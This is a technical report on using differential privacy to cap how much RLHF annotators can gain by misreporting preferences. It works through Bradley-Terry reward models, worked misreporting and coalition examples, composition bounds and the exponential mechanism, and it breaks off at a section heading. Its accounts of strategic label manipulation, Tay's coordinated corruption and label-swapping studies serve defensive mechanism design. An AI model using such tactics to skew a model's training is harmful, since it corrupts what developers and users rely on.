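# Differential privacy as approximate strategyproofness in feedback aggregation

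## Learning from people who may misreport

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the result of a computation. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006 so that statisticians could publish facts about a population without exposing anyone in it. Nissim and Xiao, in *Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy*, credit Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar with noticing in 2007 that the limit also leaves people little to gain by lying, because each person can barely change the result. Economists call a procedure strategyproof when nobody can gain by lying, so a differentially private procedure is approximately strategyproof.

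Training AI models on human feedback is a natural place to apply this. Companies that build chatbots ask many people which of two responses is better, then train a single model on the pooled answers. These people disagree about politics, tone and how cautious a chatbot should be, so anyone who cares how the model behaves may have a reason to misreport their preferences.

### From comparisons to a trained model

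The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in statistical terms in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A developer first fine-tunes a language model on good answers that people have written. People called annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and their judgements are used in training. In one comparison from the public dataset PRISM, two models were asked who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. Comparing answers is easier than writing an ideal one, and for qualities such as politeness there may be no single ideal answer.

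From the comparisons the developer fits a reward model, a function $r(x,y)$ that gives a score to response $y$ for prompt $x$. Nobody observes the scores directly. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, under which an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)}+e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

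Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by 1 point wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by 3 points wins 95%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the win rates.

Theoretical work mostly assumes a linear reward. Some fixed map $\phi$ turns each prompt and response into a list of $d$ numbers, called features, and the score is a weighted sum of them, $r(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. Learning the reward then means learning the $d$ weights in $\theta$. Writing $y^+$ for the response that the annotator chose and $y^-$ for the other one, the developer looks for the weights under which the observed choices were most probable:

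$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta \sum_j \log\sigma\big(\theta^\top[\phi(x_j,y_j^{+})-\phi(x_j,y_j^{-})]\big).$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. The features can come from the last layer of a language model, which makes $d$ large. Liu and colleagues give 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3. Developers often retrain the whole network rather than just the final weights, so the linear case is a simplification, though a useful one.

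The last stage trains the policy, meaning the model seen as a rule $\pi$ that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The developer maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the KL weight $\tau$ sets the price of moving. Without that penalty the policy tends to drift towards responses that exploit mistakes in the reward model. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves.

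### What a false report can buy

Many people made the comparisons, but the regression treats them as if they came from one person with one set of weights. Pooling many people's answers amounts to holding a vote. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that, with unlimited data and a reward function free to take any shape, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one drawn at random. Borda count is a voting rule with a well-known weakness: a voter can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last, whatever the voter really thinks of that rival.

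*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which an annotator benefits from lying. It has two annotators, here called Ada and Ben, two features, here called detail and caution, and two possible responses. Ada cares only about detail and Ben only about caution, so their true weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Response *a* has features (1/2, 1/2) and response *b* has (3/4, 0). The developer estimates each annotator's weights, adds up the resulting scores for each response, and trains the policy to give the response with the higher total.

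| | Response *a* | Response *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's true score | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Ben's true score | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total if both are truthful | 1 | 3/4 |
| Ada's score if she reports (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total after Ada's false report | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If both report truthfully, the policy gives *a*, and Ada and Ben each get a utility of 1/2. If Ada pretends to dislike caution, a feature she is indifferent to, the policy gives *b*, which raises her utility to 3/4 and lowers Ben's to 0.

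Ada reports her weights only through the responses she clicks on, so she reports (1, −1) by clicking as a person with those weights would. She can exaggerate in the same way. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a mild preference worth 0.4 points picks the response they prefer 60% of the time, while someone who wants that preference to appear ten times as strong picks it 98% of the time. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) say that a manipulation-proof rule has to block overstated intensity, and they block it by reducing each person's report to a yes-or-no vote on each question the model will face.

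The damage can be much larger than in Ada's case. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a second case in which all annotators but one want the same response, and the remaining annotator has a very slight interest in another. That annotator pretends to care intensely about a third feature, which nobody in the group values and only the other response has. The rule switches to that response, which is worth almost nothing to anyone, including the annotator who lied. This is a worst case built for a proof, and it assumes perfect estimates of everyone's reported weights. Ordinary data would rarely produce such a bad result.

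### Whether people do this

The analysis of incentives assumes that annotators care about the resulting model, and it matters only if they do. A contractor who is paid per comparison and will never use the chatbot has little reason to steer it, and more reason to save effort by clicking quickly. Users who rate responses in a product they rely on are more likely to care, as are members of a profession or community whom a developer has consulted because the model will affect them.

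Experiments show people changing their behaviour when they know that a machine is learning from it. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) recruited 217 people to play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of ten dollars and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. About half of the responders learned that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. They refused more unfair offers (three dollars or less) than the others did, though a refusal could cost them up to 15 cents of bonus. In a second experiment, with 339 recruits, some learned that only other people would face the AI, and they refused unfair offers about as often as those who were training it for themselves. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the effect in five experiments and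 finds that it persisted after players knew their choices would no longer train an AI.

It is less clear that this counts as strategy. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), players trained an AI to respond to proposals. A player who wanted only money should have accepted bad offers, even though this would teach the AI to accept them too. Players rejected the bad offers anyway, which the researchers take as a sign of intuition. The players may also have simply valued a fair AI more than a few cents. Either way, they were steering what the AI learned, but a model of annotators as careful maximisers fits them only loosely.

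Strategic behavior is clearer among users of recommendation systems. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave 750 people a custom music player and varied what they told them about its algorithm. People who were told that it mainly attended to "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who were told that it mainly attended to listening time. In a survey, nearly half said they do such things on real platforms, and some reported ignoring songs they enjoy to avoid getting too many of them. However, these users were shaping their own feeds, where one person's clicks have a large effect. An annotator among thousands has much less to gain. People have coordinated to steer a shared model in public at least once. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within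 16 hours.

None of these people were comparing chatbot responses for a reward model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) applies the ultimatum-game findings to annotators, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) states without qualification that annotators become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. The second claim relies on the Borda result, which establishes a motive to misreport but not whether anyone acts on it. The concern is therefore partly about the future, when more people will know how their feedback is counted and have a stake in the result.

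People often give false labels without any motive. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that for 18.6% of prompts, dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful. Capping the gain from lying does not address these errors, because nobody makes them for gain. But they do make deliberate false labels harder to detect. The reward signal halved only after Wu had corrupted between a sixth and a third of the labels, and the standard accuracy check hardly changed as he did so.

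### Strategyproofness, exact and approximate

Write $D_i$ for everything annotator $i$ submits, $D_{-i}$ for what everyone else submits, and $M$ for the whole procedure that turns the data into a policy. Let $u_i$ be annotator $i$'s utility from the resulting policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. The procedure is α-strategyproof if, for every annotator $i$, every $D_{-i}$ and every false report $D_i'$,

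$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(M(D_i,D_{-i}))\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(M(D_i',D_{-i}))\big]-\alpha,$$

where $D_i$ is the truthful report. It is strategyproof if this holds with α = 0. The expectation covers any randomness in the procedure and in the annotator's own noisy answers. In Ada's case a lie gained 1/4, so that rule cannot be α-strategyproof for any α below 1/4.

The condition must hold whatever the other annotators report, so an annotator who trusts the guarantee need not guess whether others are lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues use nearly the same definition but consider only lies that imitate a person with different weights, while the version above allows any pattern of clicks. They write ε for the permitted gain, but this report uses α because ε is the privacy parameter. Values of α above zero are of interest because exactly strategyproof rules can serve the group very badly.

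### Differential privacy and the noisy count

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ only in what one participant submitted. A procedure $M$ satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

With ε = 0.1, one person can change the probability of any event by at most about 10.5%. With ε = 1, the limit is a factor of about 2.7, which is a much weaker guarantee. Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, use an equivalent form that suits questions about incentives. For any non-negative utility function, changing one report changes the expected utility of the outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$.

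The procedure has to be random. If changing one person's data ever changes the output of a deterministic procedure, the probability of the new output goes from 0 to 1, which no finite ε allows.

The (ε, δ) version loosens the requirement to $\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$. This permits more accurate procedures, but δ has to be small. Even a rule that picks one of $n$ annotators at random and lets that person alone decide the outcome satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/$n$.

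The randomness a procedure needs depends on its sensitivity, the most that one participant can change the quantity it computes. Suppose 1,000 annotators each vote for style A or style B, and 540 choose A. One person can change the count for A by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. The Laplace mechanism publishes the count plus a random number $Z$ with density $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}e^{-\varepsilon|z|}$. If one of those 540 switches to B, the true count becomes 539. The distance from the true count to any published value then changes by at most 1, so the density at that value changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, as the definition requires. For a quantity with sensitivity Δ, the same argument works with noise Δ times as wide.

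The noise exceeds $t$ in size with probability $e^{-\varepsilon t}$. At ε = 0.1, it stays within 30 votes about 95% of the time. The developer announces the wrong winner only if the noise lowers the count by more than 40, which happens with probability $\tfrac12 e^{-4}$, or 0.92%. One defection raises that probability by only about a tenth of a percentage point, to 1.01%. The size of the noise does not depend on the number of voters, so 30 votes is a small error in a poll of 1,000 people but a large one in a poll of 100.

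### A running example

The calculations below use one example. A developer collects feedback from $n$ = 1,000 annotators, each of whom gives $m$ = 100 comparisons, for a total of 100,000. The reward is linear with $d$ = 10 features, far fewer than a real language model supplies but enough to show how dimension matters. The developer has also trained 8 candidate policies and must release one. Each annotator has a utility between 0 and 1 for each candidate.

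One participant's data means all 100 comparisons from that person. This annotator-level privacy is the version that matters for incentives, because a person who wants to steer the model can falsify every answer they give. One annotator can change a count over all 100,000 comparisons by 100, so annotator-level privacy requires Laplace noise 100 times as wide as in the poll above.

Of the 1,000 annotators, 20 share a strong preference that the other 980 do not. These 20 supply 2,000 comparisons, 2% of the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of the customers are well off and would mildly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. For the few who are poor, that information may decide whether they can afford to go to college.

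## Why a cap on influence caps the gain from lying

An annotator who lies changes only their own data, so the datasets with and without the lie are neighbours. *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) uses this to show that if a procedure satisfies ε-differential privacy and utilities run from 0 to 1, no misreport can raise anyone's expected utility by more than $e^{\varepsilon}-1$. At ε = 0.1, the cap is about 0.105.

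### The proof

Let $D$ be the dataset in which annotator $i$ reports truthfully, and let $D'$ be the same dataset with a false report from $i$. Suppose the procedure $M$ has a finite list of possible outcomes $o$, such as the 8 candidate policies. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[u_i(M(D'))] &= \sum_o u_i(o)\,\Pr[M(D')=o]\\
&\le \sum_o u_i(o)\,e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D)=o]\\
&= e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[u_i(M(D))].
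\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the definition of expected utility. The second applies the privacy condition to each outcome separately, and it needs utilities that are never negative, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. Subtracting the expected utility of telling the truth from both sides gives

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i(M(D'))]-\mathbb{E}[u_i(M(D))]\;\le\;(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\,\mathbb{E}[u_i(M(D))]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}-1,$$

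where the last step uses the fact that utility never exceeds 1. For outcomes that vary continuously, integrals replace the sums.

The proof assumes nothing about the other annotators' reports, so the procedure is α-strategyproof with α = $e^{\varepsilon}-1$. This remains true if honest annotators click somewhat randomly, because the inequality holds for every set of clicks they might have produced and therefore holds on average. The proof also never uses the fact that $D$ contains the truth, so the same cap applies to a switch between any two reports. For this reason, Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010) object in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* that every report becomes approximately optimal. The next section discusses this problem.

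The middle expression, $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\,\mathbb{E}[u_i(M(D))]$, can be much smaller than the final cap. Suppose ε = 1 and an annotator expects a utility of 0.01 from honesty, because the outcome they want is very unlikely. Lying can raise this utility to at most 0.027. In the earlier poll, one defection raised the wrong style's chance of winning by a factor of $e^{0.1}$, the most that differential privacy allows.

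Other writers give slightly different caps. *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions* (Roth, 2014) applies the privacy condition in the other direction, so that honesty yields at least $e^{-\varepsilon}$ times what the lie yields. The gain is then at most $1-e^{-\varepsilon}$, which is below ε. Pai and Roth round the original cap up to 2ε, which is valid for ε up to 1.

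### A tighter bound

Once ε passes 0.69, $e^{\varepsilon}-1$ exceeds 1 and the original cap excludes nothing, since no gain can be larger than the whole scale. A better bound comes from the total variation distance between two distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_S\,|P(S)-Q(S)|.$$

When utility lies between 0 and 1, a lie cannot raise expected utility by more than the total variation distance between the outcome distributions with and without the lie. Expected utility is $\mathbb{E}[u]=\int_0^1 \Pr[u>t]\,dt$, the average of $\Pr[u>t]$ over thresholds $t$ from 0 to 1. The lie can change each of these probabilities by at most the total variation distance, so it can change their average by at most that much.

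It remains to bound that distance. *Minimax optimal differentially private synthetic data for smooth queries* (2026) does so by applying the privacy condition twice, once to an event and once to its complement. The paper's argument runs as follows. Let $a$ be the probability of some event $S$ when the annotator lies, and $b$ its probability when the annotator is honest. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy,

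$$a\le e^{\varepsilon}b+\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-b\le e^{\varepsilon}(1-a)+\delta.$$

Adding the two inequalities and collecting the terms in $a-b$ gives $(a-b)(e^{\varepsilon}+1)\le e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta$, and therefore

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}\;\le\;\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

When δ = 0, the cap equals $\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$, which is close to ε/2 for small ε. A positive δ adds at most δ to it.

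| ε | Original cap, $e^{\varepsilon}-1$ | Tighter cap, $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 6.39 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 53.6 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 2,980 | 0.999 |

At ε = 8 the guarantee offers almost no protection, because it would allow one annotator to turn a nearly certain worst outcome into a nearly certain best one. A developer who wants a cap of α can solve the formula for ε and set $\varepsilon=\ln\frac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) solves for ε in the same way in a study of image privacy. A cap of 0.05 requires ε of about 0.1, and a cap of 0.01 about 0.02.

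Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, reach the same formula by imagining an observer who sees the outcome and has to guess which of two neighbouring datasets produced it. If both datasets were equally likely beforehand, the best guess is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. At ε = 0.1 that is at most 52.5%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

No smaller cap holds for every private procedure. A perverse rule could ask one person to choose between A and B, then, with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, pick the option they rejected. This rule satisfies ε-differential privacy, and a person who gets utility 1 from A and 0 from B gains exactly $\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$ by asking for B. More sensible rules can also give one person nearly this much influence. If the poll of 1,000 people had split 500 to 500, one person's switch from A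 to B would have cut A's chance of winning from 50% to 45.2%, close to the limit of 5 percentage points. Nobody has a reason to lie in a two-way poll like this one, though, because voting for the option they prefer always raises its chance of winning.

### Coalitions

Under a strategyproof rule, one person acting alone cannot gain by lying, but two people acting together may still profit. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so no bidder can gain alone by bidding untruthfully. Suppose three bidders value a picture at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. If all three bid truthfully, the winner pays 0.8. If the second bidder agrees to stay out, the winner pays only 0.3, and the two can share the 0.5 saved.

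Under differential privacy, protection weakens gradually as a coalition grows. Suppose $k$ people change their reports. Change the reports one at a time, which gives a chain of datasets from $D$ to $D'$ in which each is a neighbour of the one before. Each step multiplies the probability of any event by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so for every set of outcomes $S$

$$\Pr[M(D')\in S]\;\le\;e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D)\in S].$$

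An ε-private procedure is thus $k$ε-private for groups of $k$, and every cap above applies with $k$ε in place of ε. For $k$ = 10 and ε = 0.1, $k$ε = 1, so each member can gain at most 0.46. To limit each member of a group of ten to 0.05, the most one person could gain alone at ε = 0.1, the developer would need ε = 0.01.

Colluders cannot get around this limit by paying one another. Avigad's slides on McSherry and Talwar's paper, *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2008), apply the bound to the sum of the members' utilities, where payments between members cancel out. At ε = 0.1, ten colluders can gain at most 4.6 in total on a scale from 0 to 10, however they share it.

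A coalition can come fairly close to the cap. In the poll, ten people who switch together can turn 505 votes for A into 495. This lowers A's chance of winning from about 70% to about 30%, a drop of 39 percentage points, and the cap allows 46. One person with ten accounts has the same power as ten people, so the guarantee for individuals relies on the developer knowing who is behind each account. The cap also limits the influence of people who honestly agree, which matters for small groups such as the 20 annotators in the running example.

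When δ is above zero, the slack it adds also grows along the chain. *Minimax optimal differentially private synthetic data* gives the cap for a coalition of size k as $\tanh(k\varepsilon/2)$ times $1+2\delta/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the second factor raises the cap by only 0.02%.

### Repeated decisions

Combining strategyproof rules can also create new reasons to lie. Suppose three annotators choose among policies A, B and C by two majority votes, first A against B, then the winner against C. Each vote would be strategyproof by itself. Ada ranks the policies A, B, C; Ben ranks them B, C, A; and Cleo ranks them C, A, B. If everyone votes honestly, A beats B and then loses to C, Ada's last choice. If Ada instead votes for B in the first round, B wins that round and then beats C, so she gets her second choice.

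If a developer runs an $\varepsilon_1$-private procedure and then an $\varepsilon_2$-private one on the same annotators, the privacy levels add. The probability of a pair of outcomes is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. One annotator can change the first probability by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon_1}$ and the second by at most $e^{\varepsilon_2}$, even if the developer chose the second procedure after seeing the first result. Together, the two procedures are therefore $(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)$-private. If both of Ada's votes were 0.1-private, she could gain at most 0.10 over the two rounds, although with only three voters the required noise would swamp the votes.

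Addition overstates the risk over many rounds. Suppose a developer retrains a model every month for a year, each time with ε = 0.1, and an annotator's utility from the whole year runs from 0 to 1. Adding gives ε = 1.2 and a cap of 0.54. Kairouz and colleagues worked out exactly how fast privacy can degrade, and their theorem yields a much lower figure. For an even number $T$ of ε-private rounds, the total variation distance is at most

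$$\frac{1}{(1+e^{\varepsilon})^{T}}\sum_{\ell=0}^{T/2-1}\binom{T}{\ell}\Big(e^{(T-\ell)\varepsilon}-e^{\ell\varepsilon}\Big).$$

For $T$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, the formula gives the probability that most land heads minus the probability that most land tails. For twelve rounds at ε = 0.1 this is 0.135, a quarter of what adding the ε values across rounds would allow. One person who lies in ten rounds faces fresh noise every time, and some of it cancels, whereas ten people who lie together in one round all push a single noisy result in the same direction.

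Training a model can involve thousands of small updates that each use private data, so the difference matters a great deal. For long sequences Kairouz and colleagues also give a simpler guarantee. After $T$ rounds at ε each, the whole sequence is $(\tilde\varepsilon,\tilde\delta)$-private for any chosen slack $\tilde\delta$ between 0 and 1, with

$$\tilde\varepsilon=T\varepsilon\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}+\varepsilon\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\tilde\delta)}.$$

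For 1,000 rounds at ε = 0.01, adding up the ε values gives a total of 10, while the formula gives 1.57 with a slack of 0.00001. When ε is small, the square-root term dominates, so four times as many rounds roughly double the formula's total.

These savings are a reason to require privacy even when a small total variation distance would be enough for any single decision. Consider a rule that lets one annotator dictate the outcome with probability 5% and otherwise ignores them. Its total variation distance is 0.05, the same as the cap at ε = 0.1, but it isn't ε-private for any ε. Over twelve rounds, that annotator has a 46% chance of dictating at least one outcome, whereas under twelve 0.1-private rounds they could change the probability of any result by at most 13.5 percentage points.

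### Later stages of training

Anything a developer computes from a private result is equally private, so long as the computation does not return to the annotators' data. Researchers call this property post-processing. To prove it for δ = 0, let $f$ be any later computation, possibly random, and let $g(o)$ be the probability that $f$ turns the private result $o$ into something in a set $S$. Since $g$ is never negative, the first inequality in this section applies to it just as it does to a utility:

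$$\Pr[f(M(D'))\in S]=\mathbb{E}[g(M(D'))]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[g(M(D))]=e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[f(M(D))\in S].$$

If the developer learns the reward weights with differential privacy, then uses them to train a policy, tests it on new prompts and releases it, the cap on influence also applies to the released policy. This makes the approach practical for RLHF, because nobody has to analyse the reinforcement learning. A strategyproof way of choosing reward weights would not offer the same assurance, because annotators who had no reason to lie about the weights might have one once a later stage turns those weights into a policy.

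The condition about returning to the data is easy to violate by accident. A developer might train five policies from private reward weights and then keep the one that agrees best with the original comparisons. That choice uses the annotators' answers a second time, so the developer has to make it privately too and add its ε to the total.

### Choosing among policies with the exponential mechanism

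Adding noise works for counts, but a developer who has to release one of 8 policies cannot add noise to a policy's name. McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism handles such choices. The developer gives each option $r$ in a set $R$ a score $q(D,r)$ that depends on the annotators' data, and lets Δ be the most that one annotator can change any option's score. The mechanism then picks an option at random with probability

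$$\Pr[M(D)=r]=\frac{\exp\!\big(\varepsilon\,q(D,r)/2\Delta\big)}{Z(D)},\qquad Z(D)=\sum_{s\in R}\exp\!\big(\varepsilon\,q(D,s)/2\Delta\big).$$

Higher scores make an option exponentially more likely, and a smaller ε brings the probabilities closer together.

To prove that this is ε-private, compare the probability of an option $r$ under neighbouring datasets. The ratio is

$$\frac{\Pr[M(D)=r]}{\Pr[M(D')=r]}=\exp\!\Big(\frac{\varepsilon\,(q(D,r)-q(D',r))}{2\Delta}\Big)\cdot\frac{Z(D')}{Z(D)}.$$

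One annotator can change the score of $r$ by at most Δ, so the exponential is at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$. Each term in the sum $Z$ can change by at most the same factor, so $Z(D')/Z(D)$ is also at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$, and the product is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The formula needs the 2 because one annotator can lower the score of one option while raising the scores of its rivals. The original version omits the 2, so its privacy level is 2εΔ in Avigad's slides, and ε may mean something different in older papers.

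The mechanism is also unlikely to choose a bad option. Let OPT be the highest score. An option that trails by at least $t$ has a weight of at most $e^{\varepsilon(\mathrm{OPT}-t)/2\Delta}$, and there are at most $|R|$ such options. The total weight $Z$ is at least $e^{\varepsilon\,\mathrm{OPT}/2\Delta}$, because it includes the winner. The probability of choosing an option that trails by $t$ or more is therefore at most $|R|\,e^{-\varepsilon t/2\Delta}$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability β and solving for $t$ gives the accuracy bound: with probability at least 1 − β, the chosen option trails the winner by no more than

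$$\frac{2\Delta}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{|R|}{\beta}.$$

In the running example, suppose each annotator can approve any number of the 8 policies, and each policy's score is its number of approvals. One annotator can change each score by at most 1, so Δ = 1. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the bound is 20 × ln 160, or about 101 votes. That is about 10% of the 1,000 annotators, but it would be only about 0.1% of 100,000. With 100 annotators, the bound exceeds the number of annotators and so guarantees nothing. The number of policies matters much less than the number of annotators, since choosing among 800 policies would raise the bound only to 194 votes.

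The typical loss can be far smaller than the 101-vote bound. Suppose the policies receive 620, 600, 560, 500, 450, 400, 350 and 300 approvals. At ε = 0.1 the mechanism chooses the leader 70% of the time, the runner-up 26% of the time and the third policy 3.5% of the time. On average the chosen policy is 7.5 votes behind the leader. The bound is larger because it also covers less favourable cases, such as one in which all seven rivals trail the leader by about 101 votes. In that case the mechanism would miss the leader about 4% of the time, close to the 5% that the bound allows.

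An annotator gains little from a single lie in this example. Suppose one annotator gets utility 1 from the runner-up, 0.6 from the leader and 0 from the rest, and would honestly approve the top two. If this annotator withholds approval from the leader, the leader loses about one percentage point of probability, nearly all of which goes to the runner-up. The annotator's expected utility rises by 0.003, well below the cap of 0.05.

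McSherry and Talwar developed the exponential mechanism for auctions of digital goods, such as software, where the seller can make unlimited copies at no cost and wants the single price that earns the most. Adding noise to the best price can eliminate all revenue. If 1,000 buyers each value a program at exactly 0.50, a price of 0.50 earns 500 and a price of 0.51 earns nothing. The exponential mechanism scores each price by the revenue it would earn. If values lie between 0 and 1, one buyer can change any price's revenue by at most 1, so Δ = 1 even though that buyer might change which price is best. Privacy does not limit how a buyer's own bid affects whether that buyer pays, but an honest bid is best at any given price.

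With $n$ buyers and a grid of $n$ possible prices, the revenue loss is on the order of $(\log n)/\varepsilon$. Roth's notes call this an exponential improvement over the best exactly strategyproof auction then known, which loses on the order of $\sqrt{n}$. The loss is smaller only when the market is large enough. At ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the accuracy bound is 198 for 1,000 buyers, when $\sqrt{n}$ is 32. For a million buyers, the bound is 336 and $\sqrt{n}$ is 1,000. The constants that multiply $\sqrt{n}$ would change the market size at which approximate strategyproofness starts to lose less revenue.

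### What the result assumes

The caps assume that utility is bounded. If an annotator's utility spans a range of width $B$, the cap is $B\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$, which can be large when a lot of money is at stake. Suppose a company would earn a million dollars more from the policy it likes best than from the one it likes least. At ε = 0.1, one annotator working for that company could raise its expected profit by up to $50,000, and ten could raise it by up to $462,000. The actual gains might be far lower, but a cap that is small on a scale from 0 to 1 may not be small compared with the cost of a bribe.

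The multiplicative bound also requires nonnegative utilities. Someone who gets +1 from one policy and −1 from another might expect 0 from honesty and more from lying, but multiplying 0 by $e^{\varepsilon}$ gives 0. The additive cap still works for such utilities. For utilities from −1 to 1, Nissim and Xiao bound the positive and negative parts separately, which gives a cap of $2(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$. Using total variation distance instead gives $2\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$, which is less than half as large.

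Roth also assumes that people are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about expected utility. This still covers people who dislike gambles, because the proof works for every utility function between 0 and 1, including those that give less weight to very good outcomes. The cap may fail for people who treat a tiny chance as a large one, since they do not maximise the expectation of any utility function. Privacy still limits how much they can change each probability, but a small change may feel large to them.

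The most demanding assumption for annotation work is that utility depends only on the outcome. A contractor who clicks at random saves an hour of careful reading whichever policy the developer releases, and no value of ε reduces that benefit. The same is true of a bonus for agreeing with other annotators, or the satisfaction of stating an honest opinion. Some people might also lie because they don't want the released model to reveal their views. Nissim and Xiao model this privacy concern as a separate loss that is at most proportional to ε, so stronger privacy weakens that reason to lie as well.

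## When every report is almost as good as the truth

The cap gives annotators little reason to lie but, as Nissim and colleagues object, also little reason to tell the truth. At ε = 0.1, an honest annotator who switched to clicking at random would lose at most 0.05.

### When lying is the best strategy

Even when each person can gain only a little by lying, everyone may gain from the same lie. In an example from Nissim and colleagues, a seller of software must charge either 0.5 or 1. Suppose each of 1,000 buyers values the program at either 0.7 or 1.2. The seller asks them for their values and picks a price with the exponential mechanism, scoring each price by the revenue it would earn. Every buyer prefers the lower price, and reporting 0.7 makes it more likely, whatever the others report. A buyer who reports 0.7 can still buy the program if the price is 1, so reporting 0.7 is the best strategy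 even for those who value it at 1.2.

If all 1,000 buyers value the good at 1.2 and report that value, the mechanism almost certainly charges 1 and the seller earns 1,000. If they all follow their best strategy instead, it almost certainly charges 0.5 and the seller earns only 500. The privacy guarantee still holds for every buyer, and at ε = 0.1 none of them gains much by misreporting alone. Even when the two prices are equally likely, one false report raises the chance of the lower price by only 1.25 percentage points, worth about 0.006 to the buyer.

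Xiao (2012), in *Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness?*, calls this example somewhat artificial, because no exactly strategyproof rule could serve that seller well either. In Xiao's own example, a planner places a facility on a street of length 1, and two residents, who live at 0 and 2/3, each want it nearby. The planner uses the exponential mechanism, giving each point a weight of $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the total distance from that point to the two reported locations. If both residents are honest, the second travels 0.284 on average. If the second claims to live at 1, $D$ is the same at every point, so the mechanism picks a point uniformly and the average falls to 0.278. Xiao proves that this lie shortens the second resident's average trip at every ε, although placing the facility at the median reported location would give nobody a reason to lie. Under a rule like the planner's, an annotator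 who wants a fairly cautious chatbot could gain by claiming to want an extremely cautious one.

### Holding people to their reports

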